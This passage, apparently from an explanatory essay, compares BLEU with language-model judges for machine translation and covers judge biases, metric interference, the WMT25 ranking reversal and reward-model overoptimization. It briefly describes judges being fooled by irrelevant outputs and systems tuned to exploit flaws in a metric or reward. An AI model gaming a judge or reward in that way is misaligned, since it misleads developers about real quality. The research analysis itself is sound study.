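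Developers often copy their rivals' scores, as translation researchers did. Digital Applied (2026) describes Anthropic's June report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which averaged Anthropic's scores over five attempts but took competitors' scores from their own reports. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, does much the same, explaining that the developers' own setup might have put rival models at a disadvantage. That concern is fair, but copying scores causes the same problems here as it did with BLEU.

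Some benchmark developers report uncertainty more fully. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark with 100 tasks, runs each model five times. It gives one interval for the choice of tasks and another for variation between runs, and it corrects its paired tests for the number of comparisons. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector work, marks all the models that it can't statistically distinguish from the leader, so a buyer can choose among them on price or speed.

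Even a carefully calculated confidence interval does not account for flawed tasks. Running the models more times or adding more tasks of the same quality would not correct for faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

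## Are language-model judges repeating BLEU's history?

Language-model judges are partly repeating BLEU's history. A *language-model judge* is a language model prompted to score or compare other models' outputs. As with BLEU, researchers adopted judges after early studies found high agreement with people, and later studies found that the agreement depends heavily on the task and the raters. But the best judges now evaluate translations better than older metrics do, and researchers switch judges much more readily than they ever switched metrics.

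### How a judge works

A judge's prompt usually contains the original request, one or two outputs, and instructions for assessing them. It may also include a reference answer.

Some judges score each output separately. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, had language models rate answers to open-ended requests from 1 to 7. The prompt described the quality each score stood for, and the judges received the same instructions as the human raters. They scored each answer once per criterion, such as naturalness or coherence.

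Other judges read two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one or declare a tie. Researchers convert these verdicts into a *win rate*:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

A model with 260 wins, 40 ties and 200 losses has a win rate of 56%.

Language-model judges spread because counting shared words fails when many different answers are good. One request in the WMT test was for a news article about the opening of a shopping complex. Two excellent articles might share hardly any four-word sequences, so a BLEU score would reveal little about either. Reiter had already found that BLEU scores matched human judgments poorly for programs that generate text other than translations. Kreutzer and colleagues add that chat and other new tasks lacked decades of metric research, so developers turned to judges to evaluate and train models.

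### How well judges agree with people

The best-known early evidence for language-model judges came from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues' *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. In the same year, Kocmi and Federmann used simple templates to prompt GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge translations. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), these judges agreed with expert rankings of systems as closely as the best metrics of the time did. Such results supported language-model judges much as the 0.99 correlation had supported BLEU.

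An agreement of 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that guesses between two answers will agree with people about half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the judge and the human raters agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70.

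*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. The best judge on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences, was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 84.9% agreement but a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, which would lower the figure only to about 0.70 if the preferences split evenly. Their percentages also leave out the pairs that people called ties, which probably explains much of the rest of the gap.

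The same judges looked very different on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct:

| Judge | Released | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83.0% | 75.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% |

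Newer judges had become far better at recognizing correct answers, but their results on MT-Bench barely improved, perhaps because people's preferences vary too much for any judge to match them more closely.

The choice of raters matters at least as much as the choice of judge. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. One judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Going from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 32 billion raised the correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed near zero.

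The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so the judge was not at fault. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, but their ratings depended on the source article and hardly at all on which system had written the summary. A developer could truthfully describe this judge as well validated or as useless, depending on which panel's ratings were used. Narayanan tested only one family of judges on one dataset, but professional translators and crowdworkers have also ranked translation systems differently.

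Comparisons with individual people can also make a judge look better than it is. Researchers often measure how closely the judge matches the median of several people's ratings, then compare the result with how closely two people match each other. The median is less noisy than any one person's rating, so it is easier to match. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gave people the same advantage by comparing each rater with the median of the others. It reanalyzed judges from three studies of software tasks, such as summarizing code and explaining code changes. In each study, the best judge matched people less closely overall than a human rater did.

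GPT-4-turbo had seemed to beat human raters on the code summaries that people disagreed about most. When He et al. put a human rater in the judge's place, that rater also seemed to beat the others, so the apparent advantage came from selecting items on which the other raters had disagreed. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than the original judges. JudgeBench has right answers for a better model to find, but the clarity of a summary or the readability of code is partly a matter of taste.

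### Order, length and family

Many judges favor an answer because of its position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to choose a winner, the most consistent judge, GPT-OSS-120B, picked the same position both times for 24% of the pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 53%.

To see how this affects a win rate, suppose a judge compares models A and B on 100 prompts. It picks A's answer on 40 prompts and B's on 30, regardless of which comes first. On the other 30, it picks whichever answer comes first.

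| Order of answers | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| A always first | 70% |
| B always first | 40% |
| Both orders, counting conflicting verdicts as ties | 55% |

The standard correction is to have the judge compare the two answers in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adopts it after finding that three small judges gave inconsistent verdicts in 25% to 76% of cases when the order was reversed. The correction doubles the number of judgments, and it turns inconsistent verdicts into ties without showing which answer is better.

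A judge can also look unbiased on average and still be inconsistent, because a preference for the first answer on some pairs can cancel out a preference for the second on others. Norman and colleagues found that the first answer's share of wins was within four percentage points of half with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The bias can also change with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similarly small bias in their tests, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. It picked the second answer in both orders for 794 of them, and the first answer in both orders for only one.

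Scoring answers separately doesn't remove the problem, because the order of items in the scoring instructions can affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed order with a balanced mix of orders and found that the top-ranked answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge on average. Shuffling the order helps, but doesn't necessarily bring the scores closer to human ratings.

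Another early worry was that judges preferred longer answers, but that preference seems to have faded. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. They used only one set of instructions, so other prompts could still produce a larger effect. When Narayanan controlled for length statistically, the share of variation in the judge's scores that depended on which system wrote the summary fell only from 39.5% to 36.9%, so length explained little of the judge's ability to tell systems apart.

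Judges may also favor their own answers or those of related models. This is harder to measure, because a strong model that ranks its own answers first may be right. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses that simple comparisons do not separate favoritism from correct judgment. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, so Qwen was not simply recognizing the best answer. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, which suggests that the judges respond to something in the writing.

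The preference can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that read both images and text, and found a positive bias in nine of the 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern of this kind, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. CAREBench combines three judges to reduce the influence of any one, an approach that helps most when the judges have different biases. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that using models to check other models' judgments has limited value because the models share similar biases, so the check mostly tests consistency.

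A more basic failure is that some judges can give high scores to an output with no relevant content, as Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. BLEU would score such an output close to zero, because it would share almost no word sequences with the reference. Few developers would submit one, but the result shows that a high win rate doesn't guarantee even minimal relevance.

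### Judges against BLEU on translation

In translation, language-model judges can be compared directly with older metrics because WMT tests both on the same data. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 48 evaluators, including 12 general-purpose language models given a standard prompt. The organizers chose unusually difficult texts and used paragraph-length segments instead of sentences.

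They measured how well each evaluator ranked whole systems with *soft pairwise accuracy*. It extends pairwise accuracy by also comparing how certain the evaluator and the human raters are about each pair. For single segments, they checked how often an evaluator ordered two translations of the same text as the raters did, including ties. These are averages over 14 language pairs:

| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Ranking systems | Single segments |
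|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER (based on OpenAI's o3) | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER (based on OpenAI's o3) | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |

GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking systems but did worse than BLEU on single segments. Lavie and colleagues found the strength of the older metrics surprising and could not fully explain it. Averaging probably helps the judges, since mistakes on individual segments can cancel out over a test set, as IBM had argued for BLEU. Having a reference translation also accounts for part of the gap. With one, TASER's score on single segments rose from 0.499 to 0.549, slightly above BLEU but still below chrF and YiSi-1, a metric that compares word meanings.

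A metric that relies on a reference translation is less reliable when the reference is poor. BLEU's agreement with human rankings was 0.15 lower for language pairs with poor references than for those with excellent ones. GPT-4.1's agreement was only 0.03 lower, and several weaker judges agreed with humans more on the pairs with poor references.

Judges were also better at catching very bad translations, such as output in the wrong language. Lavie and colleagues tested whether evaluators could identify translations that people had rated below 10 out of 100. They measured this with the *F1 score*, which is high only if an evaluator finds most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. Averaged over six target languages, the score was 58% for a second human rater, 49% for Claude 4 and 33% for BLEU. Claude 4 came first among the automatic evaluators, although it did poorly at ordering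 single segments. The best evaluator therefore depends on whether the goal is to rank systems, compare two decent translations or find unusable ones.

A year later, the best language-model judges also led on single segments. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its translation models, reproduces results from WMT's 2026 evaluation. Gemini 3.6 Flash, judging without reference translations, scored 0.924 for ranking systems and 0.736 for single segments, while chrF scored 0.890 and 0.601. But not every language-model judge beat chrF. One built on Llama 3.3 70B scored lower than chrF on both measures.

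These numbers don't show how much judges improved in a year, because the measure for single segments was different. WMT (2026) also introduced a new method of human rating and replaced reference translations written from scratch with edited machine translations or synthetic references. The new references could have helped or hurt the metrics that use them.

### Unfamiliar kinds of text

Researchers develop most translation metrics on WMT data, so good results there may not carry over to other texts. To test this, *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,800 human error annotations covering news, which was familiar to the metrics, and two unfamiliar technical fields. Earlier studies had often changed the translation systems or the annotators along with the subject, but this one used the same six systems throughout and kept the same annotators within each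 of three language pairs.

Most of the metrics' apparent robustness, which rested on agreement of up to 0.69 on single segments, disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between annotators. If people agree with one another more closely on a new subject, a metric whose agreement with them stays the same has fallen further behind. On chemical texts, the metrics' agreement was between 0.78 and 0.83, compared with 0.96 among the annotators.

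Judges can also fail on unfamiliar text. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) examined translations of memes from Russian into English. The average correlation with a human evaluator was near zero or negative for a judge that scored the whole text and for three neural metrics. When those three metrics scored the memes alone, they gave higher scores to translations that stayed close to the Russian wording, while the human preferred versions that drew on an analysis of the joke. The metrics penalized good paraphrases for differing from the source, whereas BLEU penalizes them for differing from the reference.

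### Cost, repeatability and transparency

BLEU is practically free once the references exist. Judges cost more, though usually much less than people. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) presents a judge designed for low cost. Each prompt has GPT-5.4 score up to 20 segments at once, without explanations. Scoring the WMT 2026 data still took 68.2 million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and 10.7 million output tokens. At GPT-5.4's list price in April 2026, the input alone would cost about $170. That is affordable for an annual evaluation, but a developer who tests every small change would notice the expense.

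BLEU gives the same score every time for the same text, references and settings. Language-model judges come close at temperature zero, where earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues found that they repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time. At temperature 1, they did so as little as 70% of the time.

Tencent's *Hy-MT3* argues that its judge is far more consistent than people. When the judge scored each translation ten times on a 100-point scale, the standard deviation averaged 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 across ten human annotators. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it compares repeated scores from one judge with scores from ten different people. A better test would have each person score the same translation several times.

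A repeatable verdict can also be wrong. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly repeatable verdicts but had the strongest position biases of the judges they tested. BLEU is repeatable too, but it will always give a high score to the translation that gets the day of the budget vote wrong.

Judges compare worst with BLEU on transparency. Anyone can work out a BLEU score by hand and see which matches produced it. A judge can list the errors it found, which BLEU can't, and a reader can check each one against the text. But no formula connects the text to the judge's score, so researchers have to find a judge's biases by experiment. They may have to repeat the experiments for every new model, and the contrasting results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest they should do so even when the same model is given a new task.

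A company can also change or withdraw a closed model, and then nobody can reproduce the old scores or score a new system in the same way. A judge can therefore be more accurate than BLEU and still be harder to check. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, avoid this problem, and some are good judges. On RewardBench, another set of answer pairs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the labels 94.4% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the best judge in the study.

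### Are researchers stuck with particular judges?

Some old judges are still in use. *MetaSteer*, a September 2026 paper on controlling models' behavior, used GPT-4o-mini as a judge. That model came out in July 2024 and ranked 19th of 21 on MT-Bench in the tests by Norman and colleagues. *MetaSteer* did check it against one human annotator on 50 outputs and found moderately strong agreement, about 0.70. Keeping an old judge lets researchers compare their results with older ones, which was also a reason for translation researchers to keep BLEU. But one paper can't show how common this is, and a survey like the one by Marie and colleagues would be much better evidence.

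There are also clear signs that switching judges is easy. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of social reasoning, compared GPT-5, Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3 Pro on 100 responses that experts had scored. It chose GPT-5, which had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts, against 0.71 and 0.68 for the others. With a sample of 100, the 95% interval for GPT-5's correlation is roughly 0.66 to 0.83, so it may not have been the best judge, but the developers did not have to use the same judge as everyone else. Researchers who keep their models' outputs can also rescore them whenever a better judge appears.

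That freedom makes results harder to compare. A 60% win rate from one judge and a 62% win rate from another don't show which model is better. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent scores translation models with two judging methods. One averages the scores of a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, and it ranks DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first among the models that reason before answering. The other uses GPT-OSS-120B and ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fourth. A developer's choice of judging method can therefore change which model comes first. This doesn't prove that the DeepSeek judge favors DeepSeek's translations, because the two methods also use different instructions.

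Lock-in may be stronger in the tests that researchers use to validate judges. MT-Bench, from 2023, is still the most widely used of these tests, according to Norman and colleagues, although it hardly separates good judges from mediocre ones. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. A developer who relied on MT-Bench could easily choose Llama over a judge that is far better at recognizing a correct answer.

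## What happens when systems are tuned to the score that judges them?

Tuning a system to a score usually improves the system at first, but the score tends to rise more than quality does. With enough tuning, quality can stall or fall while the score keeps rising. Translation researchers saw this with BLEU and again with the learned metrics that followed. Developers of language models now see it with the scores they use in training.

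### Why a selected output looks better than it is

Every metric makes errors. Suppose that a translation's score is the sum of its true quality and an error:

$$S = Q + E$$

A developer who generates several translations and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to pick good translations, but also translations that the metric overrates. In the simplest case, quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average result is then:

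| Candidates | Gain in score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Selection improves quality in every row, but only half of each gain in score reflects better quality. With a more accurate metric, whose errors had half the standard deviation of quality, 80% would.

Publishing the best of ten model variants also exaggerates a score, but retesting that variant on new questions would remove the luck. Tuning to a metric exploits flaws in the metric itself, which remain when the test set changes. For instance, a metric that overrates wordy translations will do so on every test set.

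The example also assumes that the errors stay the same size however much the developer tunes the system. But researchers check metrics on ordinary outputs, and tuning can produce strange ones. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) point out in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* that a system tuned on BLEU without its brevity penalty would probably learn to write extremely short translations. Goodhart's law applies to metrics in this way because outputs that exploit a flaw may be rare until someone rewards them.

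### Tuning on BLEU

The statistical translation systems of the early 2000s rated each candidate translation on several *features*, such as how likely its phrases were as translations and how natural the English was. The system chose the candidate $e$ with the highest weighted total:

$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_e \sum_m \lambda_m h_m(e)$$

Here $h_m$ is a feature and $\lambda_m$ its weight. Developers had been choosing weights that made the training translations probable, but that probability is only loosely related to how well a system translates new text. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, Och (2003) instead chose the weights that gave the best score on the evaluation metric.

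This is harder than it sounds, because the BLEU score changes only when the system's first choice changes for some sentence. Most small adjustments to a weight do nothing, so a program can't follow the slope of the score uphill. Och's method uses the fact that, when only one weight changes, each candidate's total is a straight line. Suppose that three candidates for a sentence have these totals:

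- A: $2$
- B: $1 + \lambda$
- C: $-1 + 2\lambda$

The system chooses A when $\lambda$ is below 1, B when it is between 1 and 2, and C when it is above 2, so the program has to test only one value from each interval. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Thayer and Uszkoreit, 2008) explains that the program works out these intervals exactly for each sentence, combines them over all sentences and picks the value with the best overall score. It then moves on to another weight.

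Och found that training directly on the final metric often gave significantly better results, and the method became standard. Cer and colleagues later asked which metric made the best target. They tuned one system on BLEU and on several rivals, including TER, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference, and METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms. For Chinese to English, the results were:

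| Metric used for tuning | BLEU | TER (lower is better) | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.80 | 76.75 | 43.29 |
| TER | 28.81 | 71.33 | 38.65 |
| METEOR | 30.04 | 84.74 | 44.68 |

Each version scored best on the metric it was tuned to. The version tuned to METEOR scored far worse than the others on TER, possibly because METEOR's standard settings favor longer translations.

TER agreed well with human ratings when researchers used it to evaluate systems. But people tended to prefer systems tuned on BLEU, or on its variant NIST, to systems tuned on TER. A metric's correlation with human ratings therefore doesn't show how well it will work as a tuning target. Cer and colleagues concluded that BLEU and NIST were still the best choices for training, so BLEU lasted partly for a sound technical reason.

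### Google's 2016 experiment

Neural systems let researchers train a whole model on a score, rather than only a dozen or so weights. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) first trained their model to imitate human translations. They then refined it with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model receives a reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with high rewards. For each sentence, the program sampled 15 translations and compared each one's reward with the average.

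BLEU works badly on single sentences, so the reward was a similar metric called GLEU. It pools all matching sequences of one to four words, calculates precision and recall, and takes the lower of the two. A translation with no four-word match can still score above zero, but GLEU, like BLEU, favors the reference's wording. In the budget example, the translation with the wrong day would score 0.85 and the correct paraphrase 0.38.

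For English to French, reinforcement learning raised the average BLEU score of a single model from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, it gained about 0.4 points on the development data but slightly lowered the test score, from 24.67 to 24.60. The Google team then combined eight English-to-French models and asked people to rate 500 examples from 0 to 6:

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
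| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81 points, but the human rating barely changed, falling by 0.02. Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations, which could all be partly true. The sample of 500 may have been too small, the BLEU gain may have been too small for people to notice, and BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it.

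Between the phrase-based system and the first neural one, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU points would raise the rating by roughly 0.14. The experiment could probably have ruled out a gain that large if the difference in rating between two translations of a sentence had a standard deviation of 1, but not if it was 2. The paper doesn't report the standard deviation, so the result is a warning about using BLEU as a target, but it doesn't prove that the tuning achieved nothing.

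The model may also have learned something useful from reinforcement learning. Before it, adding rules against translations that were too short or left out part of the source raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 on the development data. Afterwards, the same rules added only about 0.2 points. Wu and colleagues think the model had already learned to translate the whole sentence. They still left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data because they doubted that it improved real translation quality.

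### When the same metric selects and scores

Learned metrics such as COMET match human judgments better than BLEU does, which makes them more attractive targets for tuning. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studies how such tuning affects evaluation. It defines *metric interference* as evaluating a system with a metric that also helped produce its outputs, or with a related metric. The interference is *direct* when the metric chooses among finished outputs and *indirect* when it affects the model itself, for instance by selecting its training data.

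Their main example of direct interference is *minimum Bayes risk decoding*. The system generates a set $C$ of candidate translations, in this case 20. It treats each candidate in turn as if it were the reference and chooses the one with the highest average score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{y' \in C} M(y, y')$$

Here $M$ is the metric. The method never looks at the real reference, so it isn't cheating, but it favors whatever the metric favors. Pombal and colleagues applied it to a translation model called Tower-v2-7B and compared the results with the model's ordinary output. For English to Chinese, they found:

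| Metric used for selection | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 |
| chrF | 43.97 | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Selecting by COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points, a difference that would normally mean at least a 90% chance that human raters agree with the metric. But BLEU fell by more than four points, and BLEURT, another learned metric, fell slightly. Selecting by BLEU did not raise the BLEU score.

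BLEU penalizes good paraphrases as well as errors, so its fall doesn't prove that the translations got worse. Human ratings are better evidence. At WMT 2024, a larger Tower system that used COMET in this way ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human ratings. Pombal and colleagues compared scores for individual English-to-Chinese translations from that year and found that selection had distorted COMET's relationship with human ratings much as it had distorted its relationship with chrF.

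The distortion came from a minority of translations. In about 63% of cases, the selected translation scored higher than the ordinary one on both COMET and chrF, or lower on both. In roughly a third, it scored higher on COMET but lower on chrF. An average over the test set would hide this split.

A common precaution is to tune on one metric and evaluate with another. But most learned metrics have similar designs and training data, so they share some of their errors. Selecting by BLEURT also distorted COMET scores for individual translations, though less than selecting by COMET itself. Language-model judges had the same problem. For Chinese to English, Pombal and colleagues selected translations with two of them, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore:

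| Used for selection | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Each judge's scores rose a lot when that judge had made the selection, but only a little when the other judge had. Scores on both translation metrics fell. A developer who used one judge for selection and the other for evaluation would have seen the gain confirmed, though it may not have been real.

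Indirect interference was milder. Pombal and colleagues trained versions of a small model, each on 80,000 examples chosen from a pool of 10 million either at random or by one of three learned metrics. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, so the researchers couldn't tell which selection was best. But the gain over random selection was probably real. BLEU played no part in the selection, yet it rose from 21.70 with random examples to 26.16 with those chosen by CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation.

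They also proposed a correction, MINTADJUST. It learns how COMET scores normally relate to other metrics' scores, using translations that COMET did not select. It then predicts what the COMET score should have been for a system that did use COMET. On the WMT 2024 data, the correction raised soft pairwise accuracy, which measures agreement with human rankings, from 0.8277 to 0.8278 over all systems and from 0.6775 to 0.6846 among strong systems only. One version reached 0.8656 over all systems, but it was the best of 18 tried on the same data, so that figure probably overstates the benefit. None of the alternative single metrics beat the uncorrected COMET score in this test.

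### The reversal at WMT 2025

A year later the gap between automatic and human rankings was larger. WMT had too many entries for people to rate them all, so the organizers used automatic scores to choose which ones the raters would see. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, describe a ranking that for most language pairs combined:

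- two language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, with the same prompt and no reference translation
- two learned metrics that use a reference, MetricX and XCOMET
- CometKiwi

The organizers put the five scores on a common scale and averaged them. They gave the best system a score of 1 and the worst a score equal to the number of systems. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that the learned metrics were reliable, they used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts word matches.

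Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. The system had only seven billion parameters. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, give the reward they used to train it:

$$r = 0.2 \times \text{BLEU} + 0.4 \times \text{XCOMET} + 0.4 \times \text{DeepSeek}$$

The last term is a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3, which used the same style of prompt as the two judges in the ranking. The reward and the ranking also both used XCOMET, though in different model sizes.

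The training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), can magnify small errors in a reward. It samples a group of translations for each text and converts each reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training favors that translation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If four translations receive scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the last has an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had scored 0.90. So when the translations are about equally good, a tiny difference in score can affect training as much as a real difference in quality.

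Human raters later scored translations for 16 language pairs. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. Shy-hunyuan-MT had a chance of first place in only two pairs, English to Italian and English to Korean. It had led the automatic ranking for every pair in this table:

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT's human rank | Its human score | Best system's human score |
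|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English to Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English to Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English to Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The ranks are ranges because some systems were statistically tied, and they count the human translation as an entry.

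The organizers suggest that the reward may explain the reversal, but the comparison can't prove it because no version of the system without that reward took part. Another likely cause of the Arabic result is that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that the metrics could easily miss. AyaExpanse-8B, which the organizers simply prompted to translate, scored only 2.0 with the raters.

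The preliminary report had warned that some developers had tuned their systems to the metrics in the ranking. The ranking combined several metrics as a safeguard, but learned metrics often agree with one another, and some teams had used the organizers' judging prompt as a reward. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) presented Tencent's performance at WMT as state of the art before the human results came out. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their system had a perfect automatic rank in all 31 language directions, though their table lists 11.5 for Bhojpuri.

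### How much of the improvement is real?

Tuning to a metric can still produce good translations. Human raters ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT best in ten language pairs among entries restricted to openly licensed models with at most 20 billion parameters. Pombal and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people preferred translations selected with learned metrics to a model's ordinary output. *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes Alibaba's Algharb system, which also used reinforcement learning and minimum Bayes risk decoding. For English to Chinese, the raters placed it ahead of every other system and the human translation.

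The WMT results contain an even closer comparison. Cohere's Command A took part as a general-purpose model, and another entry, CommandA-WMT, was a version that its developers had adapted for translation with preference tuning and minimum Bayes risk decoding. Both received human scores from 0 to 100 in seven language pairs. Leaving out Maasai, where both scored below 2, the results were:

| Language pair | Automatic rank, original → tuned (lower is better) | Human score, original → tuned |
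|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

The automatic rank improved in all six language pairs, but the human score improved in only four. The human score fell slightly for Czech to German and by more than half for Egyptian Arabic. The automatic rank improved about as much for Egyptian Arabic as for translation into Czech, where the tuned version was much better. A developer who looked only at the automatic ranks could not have told the best of these results from the worst. The two entries also differed in training data and in how they produced their translations, so tuning to metrics may not explain every change.

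The objection that tuning brings real improvement is therefore correct for most of these language pairs. This supports using metrics in training, but not using the same or closely related metrics to measure how much the training achieved.

### Reward models and the point where quality peaks

Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, which learns from human preferences to predict which answers people will like. The language model then learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far this training can go before quality suffers.

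"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, because collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much. It trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels, optimized answers for the smaller models' scores, and then scored those answers with the large model. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first and then fell.

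The curves depend on how far optimization has moved the answers from what the original model would write. Gao and colleagues measured this as $d$, the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When a program generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the true score $R$ follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

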